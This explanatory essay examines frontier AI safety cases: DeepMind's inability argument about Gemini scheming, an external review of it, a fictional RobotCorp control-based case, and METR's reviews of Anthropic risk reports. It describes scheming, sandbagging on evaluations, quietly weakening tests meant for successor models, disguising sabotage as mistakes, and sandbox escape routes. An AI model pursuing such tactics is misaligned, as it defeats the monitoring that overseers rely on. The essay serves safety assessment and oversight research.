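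The organisation matters in a similar way. If reviewers have 100 hours a week and programmers submit 200 changes, each change gets half an hour. If AI agents raise the number to 6,000, each gets one minute. A test of how well people review code in half an hour would then provide little evidence about the company's actual reviews.

Evidence about a wide system doesn't automatically apply to a narrower one. If a company uses a model for a year without harm, that may be because of its monitors and reviewers, and another company that buys the same model doesn't get them.

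METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an organisation-level assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Most tests of frontier models are much narrower.

### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues objectives its developers didn't intend. DeepMind made an inability argument, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm this way even if it had bad goals. This avoids the harder problem of showing that the model's goals are good.

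The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without being caught, and situational awareness is the ability to learn facts about one's own situation, such as who is watching, and use them. Write H for "the model can cause severe harm", S for "it has the stealth of the most skilled humans" and W for "it has basic situational awareness". The argument is

$$H \Rightarrow (S \text{ and } W), \qquad (\text{not } S) \text{ or } (\text{not } W), \qquad \text{therefore not } H$$

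DeepMind supported the step from H to S mainly by comparing AI with human employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. DeepMind gave Gemini five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness to show that it lacked both abilities, and Gemini did poorly on most of them.

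The logic is valid and has some redundancy, because the argument can still succeed through the awareness tests if the stealth tests are wrong. If each set of tests has a 10% chance of missing the ability it is meant to detect, and the two fail independently, the chance that both miss is 1%. But a model might deliberately do badly on both, which researchers call sandbagging, and this shared cause could bring the chance close to 10%. DeepMind acknowledged sandbagging as a limitation but did not rule it out.

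### The external review of DeepMind's case

For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months trying to find flaws in the argument. They first looked for a system model, which describes the parts of the system and how they interact, but DeepMind's paper didn't contain one. They couldn't tell whether the claim applied to the weights, the model with its scaffold, or the whole deployment. DeepMind's paper also didn't specify how many copies would run, which tools they would have, or what would happen after an update.

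The reviewers had the same trouble with the environment. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", but did not say whether this meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A model that helps a few researchers with experiments has far fewer opportunities to do severe harm than one that edits software on billions of phones. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the paper either, so the reviewers supplied their own threshold of more than a billion dollars in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

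Researchers built a system model with 11 components, including the scaffold, memory, access controls, safety monitors and two human roles. They concluded that DeepMind's tests examined only one component, the language model at the core. The others can supply abilities that the core lacks. Memory can build up knowledge of the company over many sessions, which single-session tests don't measure. A scaffold can chain together actions that each look innocent, so the whole sequence is stealthy even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

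This undermines the redundancy in DeepMind's argument. If a model is stealthy but knows nothing about its situation, an employee could include the missing facts in its instructions. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities, rather than at least one of them. Even that might not be enough if the deployment can supply both abilities.

They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated two billion dollars or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over 460 million dollars. Nobody had to evade oversight in either case, because each company had accepted the change that caused the damage.

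The Knight Capital loss is a weak example because it falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents were also both accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with scheming. Still, CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. It also suggests that a scheming AI might need only enough stealth to make sabotage look like a mistake.

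The tests were less varied than their number implies. In nine of the 11 awareness tests, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, including one in which the model had to cover its tracks. In another stealth test, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection, which if anything counts against the claim. Overall, the reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini couldn't do these tasks reliably, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in a real deployment.

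Some of the routes to harm they identified are slow. Suppose a model helps to maintain the software that DeepMind uses to test other models, and makes the tests slightly easier to pass. Nothing bad happens until a more dangerous successor passes them. This is feedback, because the model's work changes the oversight that was treated as fixed in the safety argument. In another scenario, an evaluation sandbox has an unintended route to the outside. They described this three months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents of this general kind.

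DeepMind had only a small part in the review. Mary Phuong, who led the original paper, clarified the intended main claim before the work began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft. The published review does not include a reply, but it includes one point in DeepMind's defence, that the main claim seems to have been deliberately broad because DeepMind assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

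That assumption means the argument depends on control as well as inability. Control means the measures that stop a model from doing harm it could otherwise do. DeepMind could reasonably answer that it was publishing research and never meant the paper to justify a deployment by itself. The reviewers could not determine whether that was the case, but judged the paper by the standards for a deployment decision. They also praised DeepMind for publishing its tests, listing many of the objections itself and stating its argument unusually clearly, which made it easier to criticise.

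### RobotCorp's written boundary

In a follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety case for a fictional customer, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that work beside people in places such as car factories, and it wants its programmers to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5.

Engineers who buy a component often build on the supplier's safety case, so the team tried to reuse DeepMind's. It didn't transfer well because DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google, with Google's oversight, which RobotCorp wouldn't get with the model. The harm threshold was also far too high for RobotCorp, which wanted to avoid losses above 10 million dollars, and objections to the argument remained unanswered. The team therefore wrote a new case with an explicit boundary.

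| Part of the boundary | What RobotCorp put there |
|---|---|
| Assured | The configured coding agent, with its scaffold and permissions; checks on its code; safety features in the robots; monitoring for attacks on other company systems |
| Relied on but not assured | The base model as Google supplies it; the internet; RobotCorp's other departments; laws and regulators; the person who makes the decision |
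| Left to other safety cases | Harm from human malice; harm from the agent's honest mistakes |
| Allowed to change | The model version, scaffold and permissions, but only with fresh checks before the agent can again add code to the product |

The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above 10 million dollars, a death, or more than one casualty. The team counts harm over the whole life of the products that contain the agent's code, since a robot may run that code for years.

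This boundary is much clearer than DeepMind's, so it is easier to see how much of the argument lies outside it. Barrett and colleagues divide the permitted risk as follows:

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{20{,}000}}_{\text{malice}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{40{,}000}}_{\text{mistakes}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{40{,}000}}_{\text{scheming}}$$

The draft argues only the part about scheming. Malice and mistakes account for three quarters of the permitted risk, and the team left both to safety cases it did not write. If either of those cases failed, the main claim would fail too, however good the argument about scheming was. The draft also lets harm through the robots' code use up the entire allowance for scheming, which leaves almost nothing for an agent that attacks RobotCorp's finance systems directly.

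RobotCorp can't inspect how Google trained the base model, so the team assumes that the model is misaligned and relies on control. Checks on the code should catch sabotage, and physical limits on the robots should prevent injuries if the checks fail. The draft also keeps a version of DeepMind's inability argument for extra confidence, but the team expects to remove it. After that, the case would no longer depend on the base model being harmless.

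The safety case would still depend on what the base model can do. The team assumes an adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, has read all of the company's code, and can spread an attack over many changes, but can't alter the tools that check its work. If a newer model could break into those tools, the code checks would stop being good evidence. RobotCorp also has to know when Google has changed the model, because otherwise the fresh checks won't happen.

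RobotCorp initially adopted DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people. The team withdrew it because nobody had quantified it or could measure it, and replaced it with the claim that the checks will catch at least a stated share of harmful changes planted by testers. This is an improvement because testers can plant 1,000 changes and count how many get through.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the controls might meet the target. Suppose the agent is certain to attempt sabotage, the code checks miss 1% of attempts, and the physical limits fail to prevent harm once in 400 cases. If the two layers fail independently, the chance of harm from one attempt is

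$$0.01 \times \frac{1}{400} = \frac{1}{40{,}000}$$

But the agent could try more than once. If it made 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one got past the code checks would be 63%. RobotCorp therefore plans to suspend the agent as soon as it confirms an attempt. If the suspension is instant, an attempt can get through only if the first one does, and the chance goes back to 1%.

The physical limits also cover only some of the harm. They could stop a robot arm from crushing someone, but not bad code from halting a customer's production line. A long stoppage could cost more than 10 million dollars. For that kind of harm, the code checks would have to meet the target almost alone.

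The separate safety cases also leave a gap between them. When the team compared its draft with official British guidance on insider threats, it noticed that it had not considered an AI that influences employees or helps a malicious one. Such harm involves both human malice and a scheming AI. The draft assigns each harm with mixed causes to its dominant cause, but the team had not tested that rule on such harms.

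Most of the evidence for the controls was still "to be gathered", so Barrett and colleagues didn't claim that the agent was ready for use. They changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep funding the safety work. They also recommend that AI developers give customers a safety case for each model that states the conditions under which the case holds. Makers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways already provide such conditions. Without them, each customer has to work out for itself what it is relying on.

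### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a much broader argument than DeepMind's. It covers models as of 15 July 2026, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings considers use by Anthropic's own staff as well as by customers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

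Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. Among them are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour would very probably have been noticed, and that safeguards such as monitoring, code reviews and sandboxes would probably prevent catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. Another claim is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, which amounts to claiming that the system boundary leaves out nothing important. Stating this openly is useful, but no test of a model could establish it.

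In METR's review, published on 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, Anthropic's broad argument relies on inability almost as heavily as DeepMind's did, and its conclusion will weaken as the models improve.

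They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high. The methods return "low" 90% of the time when the risk really is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high. After a result of "low", the reader's suspicion should be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 7\%$$

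So the reader has learned very little. If the methods returned "low" for only 5% of high risks, the same result would reduce the reader's probability that the risk is high to about 0.6%.

The public version of the report left out some examples that METR saw. Those examples made Jurkovic and colleagues think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version would probably trust the safeguards too much, even if everything in it was true.

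The review was better than no outside scrutiny, but it was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR could judge only what Anthropic had chosen to write down. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

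According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had a gap that went unnoticed for 11 months, and it raised its rating of one chemical and biological risk as a result. Anyone who reviewed the safety argument on paper during that time would have assumed that a safeguard was in place when it was partly missing.

### Narrow arguments and whole-system ones

DeepMind's claim that Gemini would fail certain stealth tasks is narrow, but anyone with access to the model and the tests can check it. A claim that a company's use of AI is safe covers far more of the possible harm, though it is hard to know what result would disprove it.

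Testing alone can be insufficient to support even a narrow claim. If a system passes *n* independent tests in a row, its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show a rate below one in 1,000, evaluators need about 3,000 successful tests. According to the review of DeepMind's case, safety-critical industries often require a rate of around one in a billion, which would take about three billion tests. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way in both.

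The BIG argument, which Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York proposed in 2025, starts from the whole system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Such a case addresses safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy, connects the social and technical parts of the argument, and follows established practice by matching the effort to the risk. An argument about a frontier model's abilities can be one part of the case, but it can't replace the rest. A case of this kind for ChatGPT would have had to cover what happens to users over months, which OpenAI's tests in April 2025 did not.

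The weakness of this approach is that some of its most important parts are difficult to measure. The reviewers of DeepMind's case wanted evidence about the company's safety culture and its ability to resist commercial pressure. Both matter, but a company could produce many documents about its safety culture without anyone being able to tell whether the culture was good. Bad evidence on an important question may mislead readers more than good evidence on a narrow one, because they may think the important question has been answered.

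STPA, the hazard analysis method that Leveson and Thomas describe in their handbook, can make a broad argument more specific. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets, then asks how each control action could lead to harm. An analysis of RobotCorp's plan to suspend its agent might produce the following list.

| How the suspension could fail | Example |
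|---|---|
| Nobody orders it. | The monitor accepts the agent's innocent explanation of a harmful change. |
| Someone orders it at the wrong moment. | The agent is halfway through repairing a dangerous fault. |
| It comes too late. | The harmful code is already in a robot at a customer's factory. |
| It ends too soon. | Staff restore the agent before they have checked its other changes. |

Testing Gemini by itself would reveal none of these failures. But RobotCorp can test for several of them, for example by triggering an alarm and timing the response, as Barrett and colleagues plan to do. The broad diagram shows which narrow tests are worth running. It may be incomplete, though, since an analyst who forgets a controller or a source of feedback won't ask about it.

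The two approaches therefore work best together, but combining them takes a lot of effort. Reviewing DeepMind's fairly short argument took six people about a day a week for three months, and they still had to guess at much of the system. DeepMind had claimed only that its case would cover immediate successors for four months, and the review came out almost a year after the case.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it may be premature to talk of outside auditors verifying safety cases. She writes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. This seems right about the industry as a whole, though DeepMind's case and RobotCorp's draft are partial exceptions. Both were useful mainly because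 they were specific enough for people to find their mistakes.

### Limited claims and triggers for review

A developer can make a broad subject more manageable by narrowing the safety claim. It is easier to support the claim that a particular version of a model is safe with specified tools, within one team, until October, than the claim that the model is safe. The narrower claim then needs triggers, which are conditions that require someone to review it before continuing to rely on it.

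Developers have already tried several ways to extend a safety assessment to later models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that the same assessment would cover future models within a stated scope. This saves work if new models are similar to old ones. DeepMind's four-month limit is simpler, but the reviewers objected that it wasn't tied to anything measurable. The argument depends on models lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to improve some of these, such as planning and awareness of context, because they also make a model more useful, so a model could gain them in the first month.

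RobotCorp's rule that any change to the agent requires new checks is stricter, but it covers only changes to the system. If RobotCorp started selling the same robots to hospitals, the rule wouldn't require new checks, even though a fault could hurt patients who can't move out of the way. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend triggers for changes in where a system is used and for new information about threats, which would help to cover such cases.

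Triggers also work only if someone can tell when they have been met. Anthropic sets early-warning thresholds for AI that can automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. But METR reached its view almost four months after the date in question, with access to a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data.

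Anthropic had also updated this threshold since its previous risk report. Developers sometimes have good reasons to move a threshold, such as experience showing that it was in the wrong place. But if the company that makes the claim can also change the conditions for reviewing it, outsiders need to know whether the models would have crossed the old threshold.
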